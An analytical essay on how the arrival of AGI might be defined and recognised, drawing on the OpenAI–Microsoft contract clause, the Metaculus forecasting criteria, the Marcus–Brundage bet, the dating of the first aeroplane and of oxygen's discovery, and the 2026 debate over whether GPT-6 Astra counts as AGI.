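OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly added a profit threshold to their criteria for AGI in 2023. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a summary of a report by The Information, which had seen documents that OpenAI gave to investors. Under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

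Willison asks whether this means that AGI is whatever can earn $100 billion. The word "only" suggests that being able to earn that much was necessary but might not be enough. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* likewise describes the profits as an addition to the older requirement to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

The target makes sense as protection for investors, because it stopped OpenAI's board from taking the technology away before they could be paid. But it is a poor definition of AGI. OpenAI did not expect to make an annual profit until 2029. If competitors had equally good systems, prices might fall so far that even a machine as capable as any human would never earn the money, while a mediocre chatbot with a billion users might earn it from advertising. Someone would also still have to judge whether the target had been met, because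 the clause concerned what the systems were able to earn, not what they had earned.

### Experts to check the declaration

The agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025 addressed the conflict of interest by requiring an independent panel of experts to verify OpenAI's declaration of AGI. OpenAI would still make the declaration, and it had a motive to make it too early, because it would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel agreed. The panel's review protected Microsoft against an early declaration.

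The agreement also made it matter less whether AGI had arrived. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. It would still lose its exclusive rights at AGI, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. Microsoft could now pursue AGI itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. Those limits seem easier to enforce than a ban on building AGI, because engineers can measure how much computing power a model has used.

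Edwards (2025) noted in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* that the companies did not explain who would sit on the panel or what standard it would apply. This was a serious gap, because the choice of experts could largely have determined the verdict. A panel of people who agreed with Chen and colleagues' article in Nature might have verified AGI within months, while one that required full marks on Hendrycks and colleagues' scorecard would have refused.

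### Dates instead of AGI

On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly stated that their contract's definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, had not changed. They later changed the terms that depended on that definition, and OpenAI (2026) announced the new agreement on 27 April without using the term AGI.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
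| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total |
| Selling OpenAI's products through other clouds | Restricted, with exclusive rights for Microsoft's cloud to sell access to the models until AGI | Allowed for all products |

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from this phrase that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder also reported this. The announcement does not mention what happened to Microsoft's access to research methods.

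The new terms rely on fixed dates instead of an expert judgement that could be disputed. The companies may have made the change partly because they couldn't define AGI well enough for a contract, since both gave greater predictability as a reason. But OpenAI also wanted to sell through other cloud companies, and the two might have rewritten the deal for that reason even if they had agreed on a perfect definition.

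OpenAI announced the "AGI era" a little over four months later. Under the October terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel and could have ended the payments. Under the April terms, no announcement by OpenAI changes what it owes Microsoft, and neither does its president Greg Brockman's description of AGI as a "spiritual concept".

### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus is a website where people make forecasts and get scores for accuracy. Its easier question about AGI, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system to do four things:

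- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots.
- Get at least 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas. These ask what a pronoun refers to, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big."
- Do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from pictures of the pages.
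- Learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four criteria as met by February 2026. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the video game.

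His count is broadly reasonable, but each item is open to challenge. Metaculus requires a single system, and the three achievements belong to three different models, though a newer model could probably do all of them. The SAT criterion also requires that the training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Outsiders can't check this for GPT-4, because OpenAI hasn't published a list of the huge amount of text it was trained on. The Turing test criterion refers to the Loebner Prize, a contest that nobody has held since 2019. Metaculus eventually resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as "Ambiguous". GPT-4.5 fooled most of Jones and Bergen's judges in five minutes, but someone has to decide whether that test meets the criterion.

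The harder question comes from Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. It also has four criteria. The system must:

- Pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, with judges who are trying to catch it out.
- Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, when given a suitable robot body.
- Get at least 75% in every subject of a large multiple-choice exam, and 90% on average.
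- Solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, at the first attempt.

Current models should pass the written tests easily, and the car looks like the hardest part. Many definitions of AGI, including Hendrycks and colleagues', would leave it out. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a betting site, includes the condition that "at least some humans" can complete all the criteria. Meeting them all is a high standard, because few people could average 90% on an exam covering dozens of subjects from law to physics.

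Metaculus still listed both questions as open in 2026. The median forecast was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. The figures were the same in July, so they may not reflect GPT-6 Astra.

The two forecasts have moved in opposite directions. In October 2025, forecasters expected weakly general AI in August 2027 and general AI in October 2033. By summer 2026, the first date had moved about three weeks later and the second nearly three years earlier. In December 2024, forecasters had expected weakly general AI in October 2026, so by summer 2026 that date had slipped by almost eleven months, while models improved greatly.

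People forecasting weak AGI are probably predicting when the question will close, rather than when weak AGI will arrive. Otherwise, they would have become more pessimistic about weak AGI while becoming more optimistic about strong AGI, which would be strange. The question closes only when one system has met all four criteria in public and Metaculus accepts the result. That could take years, however good the models are, if no company cares about meeting the criterion that involves a video game from 1984.

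### The trouble with Montezuma's Revenge

The game was a sensible choice in 2020 because learning it in 100 hours seemed to require something like curiosity or planning. The player has to collect keys and avoid traps through a long series of rooms and rarely earns points, so a program that learns by trial and error gets almost no sign of whether it is doing well. In 2015 a DeepMind program that played many other Atari games better than people scored zero on this one.

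Since then the criterion has become a worse test of the ability it was meant to measure. Programs built for Atari games learned to play this one well, but they needed far more than 100 hours of practice and couldn't do much else. Language models became general by learning from text, which includes maps and instructions for the game. If a model has read a map of all 24 rooms, it's unclear whether it would be learning the game or just following directions. Astra's near-perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is much better evidence of the ability that the criterion was meant to measure, but it doesn't count towards Metaculus's question because ARC-AGI-3 isn't on the list.

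*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that the Metaculus question was "resolved in spirit" as early as 2020 by GPT-3, a language model, and Agent57, a DeepMind program that played Atari games. But these were two systems, and Metaculus requires a single system in order to rule out such combinations. The system must be able, for example, to explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe its progress in a game it is playing.

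Participants have argued about whether this requirement is enough. Critics say that three of the four tasks are narrow, so a developer could train a system on them without making it good at anything else. Defenders reply that the tasks are so different that a single system able to do them all, without special training for each, would have to be general. The defenders would be right if nobody aimed at the criteria, but four tasks are few enough that a developer who did could train a system for each one.

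Loose criteria cause a different problem. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* would pay out if weak AGI had been achieved "in retrospect" and industry experts agreed. One user wanted to bet but refused these terms because they thought industry experts were biased. Another bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a single system. This person was apparently betting on Metaculus's list of criteria, although the market's own rule was about expert opinion.

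Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a market on whether Barnett's criteria match the concept of AGI. Once a system meets the criteria, the market resolves according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling that system AGI. It stood at 76% in favour of "too weak", but with only seven traders this is very weak evidence. The creator had to rely on personal judgement to decide whether a precise test captures the concept, and no list of tasks could replace that judgement.

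This trade-off affected the contract too. A $100 billion target was easier to check than "most economically valuable work", which was open to dispute, but it had little to do with intelligence and was further from what people cared about. Leaving the decision to a panel made it a matter of judgement again and raised the question of who should judge.

### Marcus and Brundage's bet

Gary Marcus, who rejected the claim that AGI had arrived in Nature, has also put his doubts in a form that could prove him wrong. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, where he worked on policy. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten things by the end of 2027:

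- Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarise it accurately.
- Do the same for a new novel.
- Write engaging short biographies without making things up.
- Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of reliable, bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
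- Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
- Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, again with little or no help.
- Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, also with little or no help.
- Turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

The bet is still running. Its rule for combining the tasks falls between the two standards that Chen and Hendrycks used. AI may fail at two tasks, so failing at one can't decide the result by itself, as failing at *Montezuma's Revenge* can on Metaculus. But three of the ten tasks require work of prize-winning quality, and even if AI does the other seven, it must do one of those three for Brundage to win.

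The last task on the list is the easiest to judge because a program can check each translated proof, although people could still argue about how many proofs AI must translate to show that it can translate "any" of them. The prize-winning tasks are closest to what people mean by great intelligence, but they are the hardest to judge. For example, people could argue for a long time about whether the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture is worthy of a Nobel Prize, partly because there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics.

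### Why an imperfect test can still help

Marcus and Brundage disagree about how fast AI is progressing, but they agree on ten tasks that would bear on it. Their remaining disputes are about specific facts, such as whether a legal brief contains an invented case, which a lawyer can check. The criteria on Metaculus can be checked in the same way. People who disagree about what "general" means could still watch a recording of a model playing *Montezuma's Revenge* and count the rooms it reaches.

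A written criterion also makes it easier to tell whether people are moving the goalposts. Someone who accepted a test in 2020 and rejects it after a machine passes has to explain what was wrong with it. The explanation may be good, as the chess sceptics' was, but everyone can compare it with what the person said before. Without a record, people can easily believe they never thought much of the test.

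Fixing a test in advance constrains only the people who accepted it. A critic who thought from the start that Metaculus's four tasks were too narrow has no reason to change their mind if a system completes them. A test is also less useful when someone can profit from the gap between its wording and its purpose. A forecaster loses some points if Metaculus closes a question on a technicality. Microsoft and OpenAI could have lost billions of dollars, so each had reason to exploit any weakness in the definition and to fear that the other would. That may explain why forecasters still use criteria known to be flawed, while the two companies gave theirs up.

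## How the first aeroplane and the discovery of oxygen were dated afterwards

Nobody agreed in advance on what would count as the first aeroplane or the discovery of oxygen. People settled on dates for both afterwards, but the two disputes were about different things. Most of those who doubted the Wright brothers didn't believe they had flown. Chemists largely agreed on who had collected the new gas, but not on what it was.

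### Four flights in one morning

On 17 December 1903, Orville and Wilbur Wright took turns flying a machine with a petrol engine over the sand near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission lists four flights:

| Start | Pilot | Time in the air | Distance over the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:35 | Orville | 12 seconds | 120 feet (37 metres) |
| 11:00 | Wilbur | about 12 seconds | about 175 feet (53 metres) |
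| 11:40 | Orville | 15 seconds | just over 200 feet (61 metres) |
| 12:00 | Wilbur | 59 seconds | 852 feet (260 metres) |

The distances are short partly because the brothers flew into a strong wind. According to the National Park Service's *Wilbur and Orville Wright*, the machine moved at 6.8 miles an hour over the ground on the first flight, but at 34 through the air. In 12 seconds it passed over 120 feet of sand and through about 600 feet of air. The distance through the air matters more for judging whether it could fly, because a wing produces lift by moving through air.

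Five local people watched, three of them from the nearby life-saving station. After the fourth flight, a gust of wind overturned the machine and wrecked it.

Orville telegraphed his father that day. The telegram, quoted in Wright State University Libraries' *December 17 1903 Success Four Flights* (2017), gave the longest flight as 57 seconds instead of 59 and mentioned that the brothers had "started from level with engine power alone". Three days earlier, Wilbur had taken off down a slope and stayed up for about three seconds, but the brothers didn't count it as a success because he landed lower than he had started.

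They later explained more fully what was new. In the words quoted in National Geographic's *First Flight* (2003), a machine carrying a man had raised itself by its own power, flown forward "without reduction of speed", and landed at a point as high as its starting point. These conditions rule out a glider trading height for distance and a fast machine coasting as it slows down. If an aircraft flies through steady air and ends up as high and as fast as it began, its engine must have replaced the energy it lost to drag.

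### Why people doubted the Wrights

In a January 1904 statement to the Associated Press, which Smithsonian Education reproduces, the Wright brothers called their flights "private trials". They flew much further over the next two years, including 24 miles in a single flight in October 1905. They then stopped flying until 1908 because they wanted to sell the invention before anyone could copy it.

In January 1906 *Scientific American* doubted the reports of the Wright brothers' long flights. By December it was crediting them with "the first successful aeroplane flying machine", as quoted in EBSCO's *Wright Brothers' First Flight*. Many Europeans remained sceptical until August 1908, when Wilbur flew in front of crowds near Le Mans in France. Orville flew for the US Army in Virginia the next month. These public flights gave people more reason to believe that the brothers had flown in 1903.

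The Smithsonian Institution took longer to accept the Wrights' claim. Its head, Samuel Langley, had built a piloted aeroplane with $50,000 from the US Army. It crashed twice in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew, according to American Heritage. In 1914 Glenn Curtiss, an aircraft maker in a patent fight with the Wrights, repaired and modified Langley's machine and made short flights with it. The Smithsonian then displayed it as the first aeroplane *capable* of sustained free flight with a person on board.

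Langley blamed his crashes on the launching gear. The crashes didn't by themselves refute the Smithsonian's claim, because a machine can be capable of flying without having flown. But Curtiss had changed the wings and their bracing, among other things, so his flights were poor evidence about the machine Langley had built. In 1942 the Smithsonian published a list of the changes and dropped its claim.

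Orville had sent the 1903 machine to a museum in London in protest, and it came to the Smithsonian only in 1948, after his death. Under the contract, his heirs can take it back if the Smithsonian ever says that an earlier aeroplane could carry a person in controlled, powered flight. The Smithsonian's support for the Wrights is therefore no longer independent evidence, although the case for them is strong without it.

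### Other standards and other winners

The usual standard for the first aeroplane is sustained, controlled, powered flight in a heavier-than-air machine with a person on board. Other standards give different dates:

| Standard | Earliest machine | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving level ground under its own power with a pilot | Clément Ader's *Éole*, which flew about 50 metres by his own later account | 1890 |
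| Powered flight of half a mile, with or without a pilot | Langley's steam-driven model No. 5 | 1896 |
| Sustained, controlled, powered flight with a pilot | The Wrights' first powered machine | 1903 |
| The same, including a full circle | The Wrights' second powered machine | 1904 |
| Powered flight from wheels, in front of official observers | Alberto Santos-Dumont's *14-bis* | 1906 |

Brazilians learn at school that their countryman Santos-Dumont invented the aeroplane. The Wright brothers were already insisting on level ground and engine power on the day they flew, and they had been working on control for years, which counts against the suspicion that Americans chose a standard to suit them. The brothers had good reason to care about control, since the glider pioneers Otto Lilienthal and Percy Pilcher had both died in crashes.

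"Controlled" and "sustained" are vague. American Heritage describes the 1903 machine as hard to control and unable to turn. In Orville's account, Wilbur had it "under much better control" after the first three or four hundred feet of the last flight, and kept a fairly even course until about 800 feet. Someone could reasonably say that only this flight was both controlled and sustained, but the date would be the same because all four flights took place on the same morning. Requiring the machine to turn as well would move the date by less than a year.

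### Who discovered oxygen?

At least three people have a claim to have discovered oxygen. According to *Fire-air and dephlogistication* (Severinghaus, 2003), Scandinavians learn that the Swedish apothecary Carl Wilhelm Scheele discovered it. Scheele dated his discovery of "fire air" to 1772 but didn't publish it until 1777. He said he had described it in a letter to the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier in 1774, but Lavoisier denied receiving the letter.

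Americans learn that Joseph Priestley, an English clergyman, discovered oxygen. He collected the gas in 1774 by heating red oxide of mercury, and first took it for nitrous oxide. In 1775 he decided that it was air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, a substance that chemists thought burning things gave off. Lavoisier, who did similar experiments, at first thought the gas was just very pure air. By 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct gas and one of the two main components of the atmosphere.

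In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argues that nobody can say exactly when oxygen was discovered. If having some in a jar were enough, everyone who ever bottled air would have discovered it. If the discoverer has to know what it is, Priestley doesn't qualify, because he believed in phlogiston all his life. Lavoisier was also wrong about oxygen, since he thought the gas formed when a "principle of acidity" combined with caloric, a supposed heat substance. Some chemists still believed in caloric in the 1860s, long after chemists had accepted oxygen.

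Kuhn concludes that discovering a new kind of thing involves finding out both that it exists and what it is. This takes time, so any exact date for the discovery of oxygen between 1774 and about 1777 is arbitrary.

One cause of the delay was that chemists' standard test of air quality, designed for gases they already knew, could not distinguish ordinary air from something better. They mixed two volumes of the sample with one volume of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured the gas that was left. Ordinary air left one volume, and worse air left more. The new gas also left about one volume, so Priestley and Lavoisier took it for air. Much later, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found that almost no gas remained.

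Kuhn requires a discoverer to be right about what the thing is, but he doesn't specify how right. In *Kuhn on Scientific Discovery*, Samuel Schindler discusses the philosopher Robert Hudson's proposal that a discoverer only needs a description good enough to pick the thing out. Hudson thinks Priestley had one, since he could identify the gas as a highly breathable part of ordinary air. Schindler objects that this would make discovery too easy. Physicists would have discovered the electron decades before J. J. Thomson, who is usually credited with discovering it in 1897, because they could have picked out streams of electrons by the green glow they make on the wall of a glass tube. Schindler thinks a discoverer must identify enough of a thing's essential properties to distinguish it from everything else known at the time.

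Schindler also sees little difficulty in saying that Priestley discovered that oxygen exists and Lavoisier discovered what it is. This seems a better answer than Kuhn's, because "Who discovered oxygen?" combines two questions, and each has a fairly clear answer if we set aside Scheele's unpublished work.

Discoveries are easier to date when scientists know what they are looking for. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, for example, so they could recognise it when they detected it in 2012.

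Oxygen kept fires burning long before anyone had a theory about it. The imprecise date of its discovery doesn't make oxygen vague or relative to context. Similarly, people could argue for decades about when they recognised AGI even if there was a precise fact about when somebody built it.

### What nobody could know in 1618

Some truths about an event can be known only later. The American philosopher Arthur Danto identified what he called narrative sentences, which, in a definition quoted in *The Pasts* (Roth, 2012), "refer to at least two time-separated events, and describe the earlier event". His best-known example is "The Thirty Years War began in 1618." The sentence describes an event in 1618, but nobody could have known it then, because it also depends on the war's ending in 1648.

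Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens, including people's thoughts, as soon as it happens. Even this chronicler couldn't have written that sentence in 1618. Van den Akker (2025), in *Knowledge and Narrative*, discusses another of Danto's examples, in which nobody can truthfully say that a man planted a prize-winning rose until the rose has won a prize.

Roth draws the more radical conclusion that people make the past, rather than find it, by fitting descriptions to experience. Danto's examples don't require this, because the fighting lasted thirty years regardless of whether historians later named it the "Thirty Years War".

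Whether something was the first of its kind usually doesn't depend on the future in this way. On the evening of 17 December 1903, the chronicler could have written that the Wrights had made the first sustained, controlled, powered flight, because that depended only on what had already happened. But it was too early to write that they had begun the age of air travel.

### Three reasons for recognising something late

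Robert Northcott (2026), in *What did Danto show?*, distinguishes Danto's cases from ordinary ignorance and from cases where people lack a concept. That gives three reasons why people may recognise something only in hindsight:

- The evidence arrives late. People who doubted the Wrights in 1906 knew what flying was, but hadn't seen what the five witnesses saw.
- The significance of an event depends on what happens next. When an animal population splits in two, nobody can know whether a new species has begun to form, because that depends on many later generations.
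- People don't yet have the right concept. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours looking for fossils in a Welsh valley and didn't notice the scratched rocks and perched boulders that a glacier had left all around them. Darwin later wrote that a burnt-down house did not tell its story more plainly.

Collecting more evidence at the time helps with the first problem but not with the second. It can help with the third only if it leads someone to a new concept, as Lavoisier's experiments did. Northcott therefore argues that the possibility of better concepts in future is no reason to give up investigating now.

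### Is today's AI like the Wrights' machine?

Someone on an online forum compared today's AI to the aeroplane of 1903, which flew a few hundred feet, which nobody could control, and which was wrecked the day it first flew. It was terrible but still an aeroplane, and because its successors became useful within a few years, people now date the aeroplane from 1903. The forum user suggested that AGI may also be here already, and that we will be able to tell only in hindsight. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think that people can identify AGI only afterwards.

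The argument is right that the first example of something can be very bad, so a sceptic can't show that AGI hasn't arrived just by listing mistakes that AI models make. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also thought this.

But the argument is wrong about control. The machine counts as the first aeroplane because Wilbur controlled it well enough for part of a minute. If nobody had been able to control it at all, it wouldn't have met the standard, and the Wrights' claim would have to rest on a later machine. The same case for an AI model would have to show that the model already has every ability AGI requires, at least to a low degree. GPT-5's zero for storing memories would be a problem if AGI requires that ability, whereas a low score might not be.

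The argument also relies too much on what came later. Lilienthal's gliders were ancestors of the modern airliner too, but they still had no engines. If everyone had lost interest in flying in 1904, the Wrights would still have flown in 1903, though few people would remember it. Later success can make today's models historically important without giving them abilities they lack now.

*ChatGPT is our Wright Brothers moment* compares ChatGPT to the Wrights' machine, partly because ChatGPT let the general public imagine AI in their own lives. That seems more like 1908, when crowds saw Wilbur Wright fly, than 1903, when five people saw the first flights.

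Late evidence could delay recognition of AGI, but probably less than it delayed recognition of the Wrights, because so many people can try the models themselves. A change in the concept of AGI seems more likely to matter. People might come to use "AGI" for whatever the most successful models turn out to be, much as Turing expected people to start speaking of machines as thinking. This would resemble the oxygen case only if people changed their usage because of a better theory of intelligence.

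### Does general intelligence have a physical core?

People agree on the basic physics of aeroplane flight. In steady, level flight, lift equals weight and thrust equals drag. People can disagree about how many seconds count as "sustained", but they can't reasonably disagree about whether a wing is holding a machine up.

Flight also depends on context, but physics tells us exactly how:

lift = ½ × ρ × v² × S × C

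Here ρ (rho) is the density of the air, v is the machine's speed through it, S is the area of the wing, and C is a number that depends mainly on the wing's shape and angle. On Mars, the air is about a sixtieth as dense as ours and things weigh 38% as much. Since lift grows with the square of the speed, the Wrights' machine would have had to fly nearly five times as fast there to stay up. So we can use its performance in one setting to work out what it would need in another.

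Nobody has an equation like this for intelligence. We can't calculate how well a model would manage a building project from how well it plays unfamiliar games. Legg and Hutter, Chollet and Gamez all proposed a core for intelligence, but somebody still has to choose part of the context to apply their definitions, which can give different results for the same system. The g factor doesn't supply a core for machines either, because a machine can be strong in one ability and weak in another that usually accompanies it in people, as GPT-5 was.

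General intelligence could still have a core that nobody has identified. Oxygen differs from every other element in having eight protons in each atom, but chemists in 1775 couldn't have known that. A future theory might explain just as clearly what general intelligence is, and historians could then use records of today's models to work out which of them had it.

Chemists once thought air was one substance, then learned that it was a mixture. General intelligence could also turn out to be a mixture of abilities that happen to occur together in people. If so, historians may be able to say when machines acquired each ability, but the date of the first AGI will depend on which abilities they decide to include.

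## The claim that GPT-6 Astra will be seen as the first AGI

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about that time. He added, "I think it might be about this model." Within a week, some people had said that AGI had certainly arrived, others that it hadn't, and others that the term meant too little for anyone to tell.

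### What Brockman, Altman and Huang said

Brockman gave his own opinion as well as a prediction. *Reaching AGI* (Reece, 2026) quotes him leaving readers to decide whether Astra qualifies, then saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). But he did not officially declare that OpenAI had reached AGI. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report from The New Stack in which he calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that no contract depended on the term any more.

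Brockman's prediction could be right even if his opinion is wrong, because people may remember Astra as the first AGI even if it lacks an ability that AGI requires. Astra may also qualify as AGI while a later, more famous model gets the credit. Bauschard (2026), who writes about education, points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that Brockman was making a historical claim, like a claim about which phone began the smartphone era, rather than reporting that Astra had passed a test. Bauschard calls Astra "proto-AGI".

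Sam Altman had been much less enthusiastic about the term. In an interview that Sources' *Trailer* announced for 1 September, two days before the launch, he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", Information Age reported. He and Brockman disagree less than it seems, because Brockman also thinks the term is fuzzy, and a fuzzy term can still apply to a clear case. Still, it is odd to end a product launch with a term that the company's chief executive has just called irrelevant. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term and that Brockman was using it as one.

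Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was more definite, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived." According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he credited Astra, said that OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and promised 400,000 more. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, adds that Huang had deleted an earlier post giving the number as 300,000. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

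TechSpot reports that Huang had already declared AGI in March. He cited the success of OpenClaw, an AI agent, and claimed that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. On a later earnings call he described the milestone as senseless. He makes money if people believe that AGI runs on Nvidia's chips, so his declaring AGI is very weak evidence that it has arrived, though he could still be right.

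### What the critics thought was missing

The AGI Society replied on 10 September by comparing Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. It noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. The proposed tests vary widely. In the Lovelace test, a machine has to create something that its designers can't account for. In the coffee test, named after Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. In the employment test, proposed by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, a machine has to do the jobs that people are paid to do.

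The only evidence the AGI Society could cite for Turing's test and the Lovelace test came from earlier GPT models. Astra's own scores are uneven. It got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and between 41% and 60% on four others, including one of very difficult exam questions. Brockman had told reporters that Astra's ability to operate a computer was particularly important, and that it often worked at superhuman speed. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests that ability. So it may be much faster than an office worker but still leave some of the work undone or wrong.

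The AGI Society also warns against giving Astra credit for what other systems have done. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form a computer could check. Anyone who thinks solving such a problem takes general intelligence should consider the unreleased model the first AGI. Metaculus requires one system to meet all its criteria for a similar reason.

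Gary Marcus complained that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and called the post "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, a blog post from the consultancy Forrester, quotes this and accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. It says he helped to write Hendrycks and colleagues' scorecard but then shifted the debate to the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. Forrester is right that writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize is a strange requirement for matching an ordinary person. But Marcus made the bet at the end of 2024, about ten months before the scorecard appeared and long before anyone had seen Astra, which counts against the accusation.

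Rebecca Johnson told Information Age that, on the public evidence, Astra had not achieved AGI "because there is no sufficiently stable definition" to judge it by. She thinks AGI has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". However, if she is right about the definition, it is just as hard to say that Astra isn't AGI. Toby Walsh objected more specifically that ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system reasons about new problems and adapts to them, but leaves out many other parts of human intelligence. He suspects that the "general" in AGI means there will never be a single test for it.

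Goertzel has used Astra, and told Musser that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster. This is a weak objection, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do, and nothing else, would meet most definitions of AGI. A stronger objection would be that he can do things Astra can't, and he thinks he can because he finds that it lacks a creative spark. That would be worth testing, but someone would first have to specify what a creative spark produces.

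### Why Narayanan and Kapoor think we have to wait

Brockman expects hindsight to favour Astra. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, had argued sixteen months earlier that only hindsight could tell us whether any system was AGI. They were writing just after OpenAI released o3, which some commentators were already calling AGI. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. AGI matters because of the effects that people expect it to have, such as explosive growth, mass unemployment or catastrophe.
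2. A definition of AGI nevertheless has to be about properties of the AI system itself.
3. A system's properties are only loosely connected to its effects, which depend greatly on how people deploy it.
4. So when a company releases a system, nobody can know whether it will transform the world.
5. So we can meaningfully judge whether it was AGI only afterwards.

Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is for the claim that a system's properties are only loosely connected to its effects. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to spread through the economy, because companies had to develop products, train workers and reorganise themselves. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's *capability*, how well it solves the tasks it gets, from its *power*, its ability to change its environment. People decide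 how much power to give it. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor don't think we will or should let AI systems run large medical experiments on people, so they conclude that no AI will fully replace a medical researcher, however capable it becomes.

They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the Manhattan Project had reached its goal once the bomb exploded, and its use immediately affected the war and world politics. They expect AGI to bring neither such clear proof of success nor such immediate effects.

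They find fault with each of the usual kinds of definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by work. They consider this a description of the world, so they think testing a lone system against it in a laboratory would be a "category error". Definitions that require humanlike understanding are hard to check because we can't easily see how a model works inside. Definitions based on test scores encourage developers to build systems that pass the tests but aren't useful.

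To show how little the label "AGI" might mean, they imagine a better version of o3 that can always find the right web page and run any code it needs. Language models are mediocre at chess, but this one would download a chess program and beat everybody. It would plausibly satisfy some definitions of AGI, yet it couldn't learn a new skill from experience without further training, and it would probably fail badly at many real-world tasks.

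### Should effects decide what counts as AGI?

The argument has a gap. If being AGI depends only on a system's own properties, then on 3 September 2026 Astra was AGI, was not AGI, or was a borderline case, and later economic changes cannot alter that. We would have to wait only if a system had to transform the world to count as AGI. In that case, calling Astra the first AGI before it had done so would be like saying in 1618 that the Thirty Years War had begun, when nobody could yet know how long the war would last.

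It would be strange to define AGI by the effect a system actually has on the economy. Suppose OpenAI made two identical copies of Astra, released one and locked the other in a vault. If the released copy transformed the economy, it would be AGI and the other would not, even though they have the same abilities. We avoid this problem if we treat general intelligence as a disposition, as biologists treat fitness.

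Large effects don't require general intelligence either. The shipping container transformed world trade. It would also be hard to say which model had caused an economic boom. By November OpenAI already had GPT-6.2, and if growth took off in the 2030s, dozens of models from several companies would probably have contributed.

The medical researcher example is a case of masking, because a law against letting AI run drug trials would limit what a model did without reducing its ability. So we can read OpenAI's charter as describing what a system would do if somebody gave it the work. On that reading, being AGI is a property of the system, relative to some assumptions about its tools and colleagues.

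Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't find out in advance whether a system could do real jobs, because no laboratory can imitate the messy conditions in which people work. This is a better argument for waiting, but it only justifies waiting for evidence, which can arrive long before the whole economy has changed. For example, a building firm that lets a model manage a project for six months will learn a lot about whether the model can do that job.

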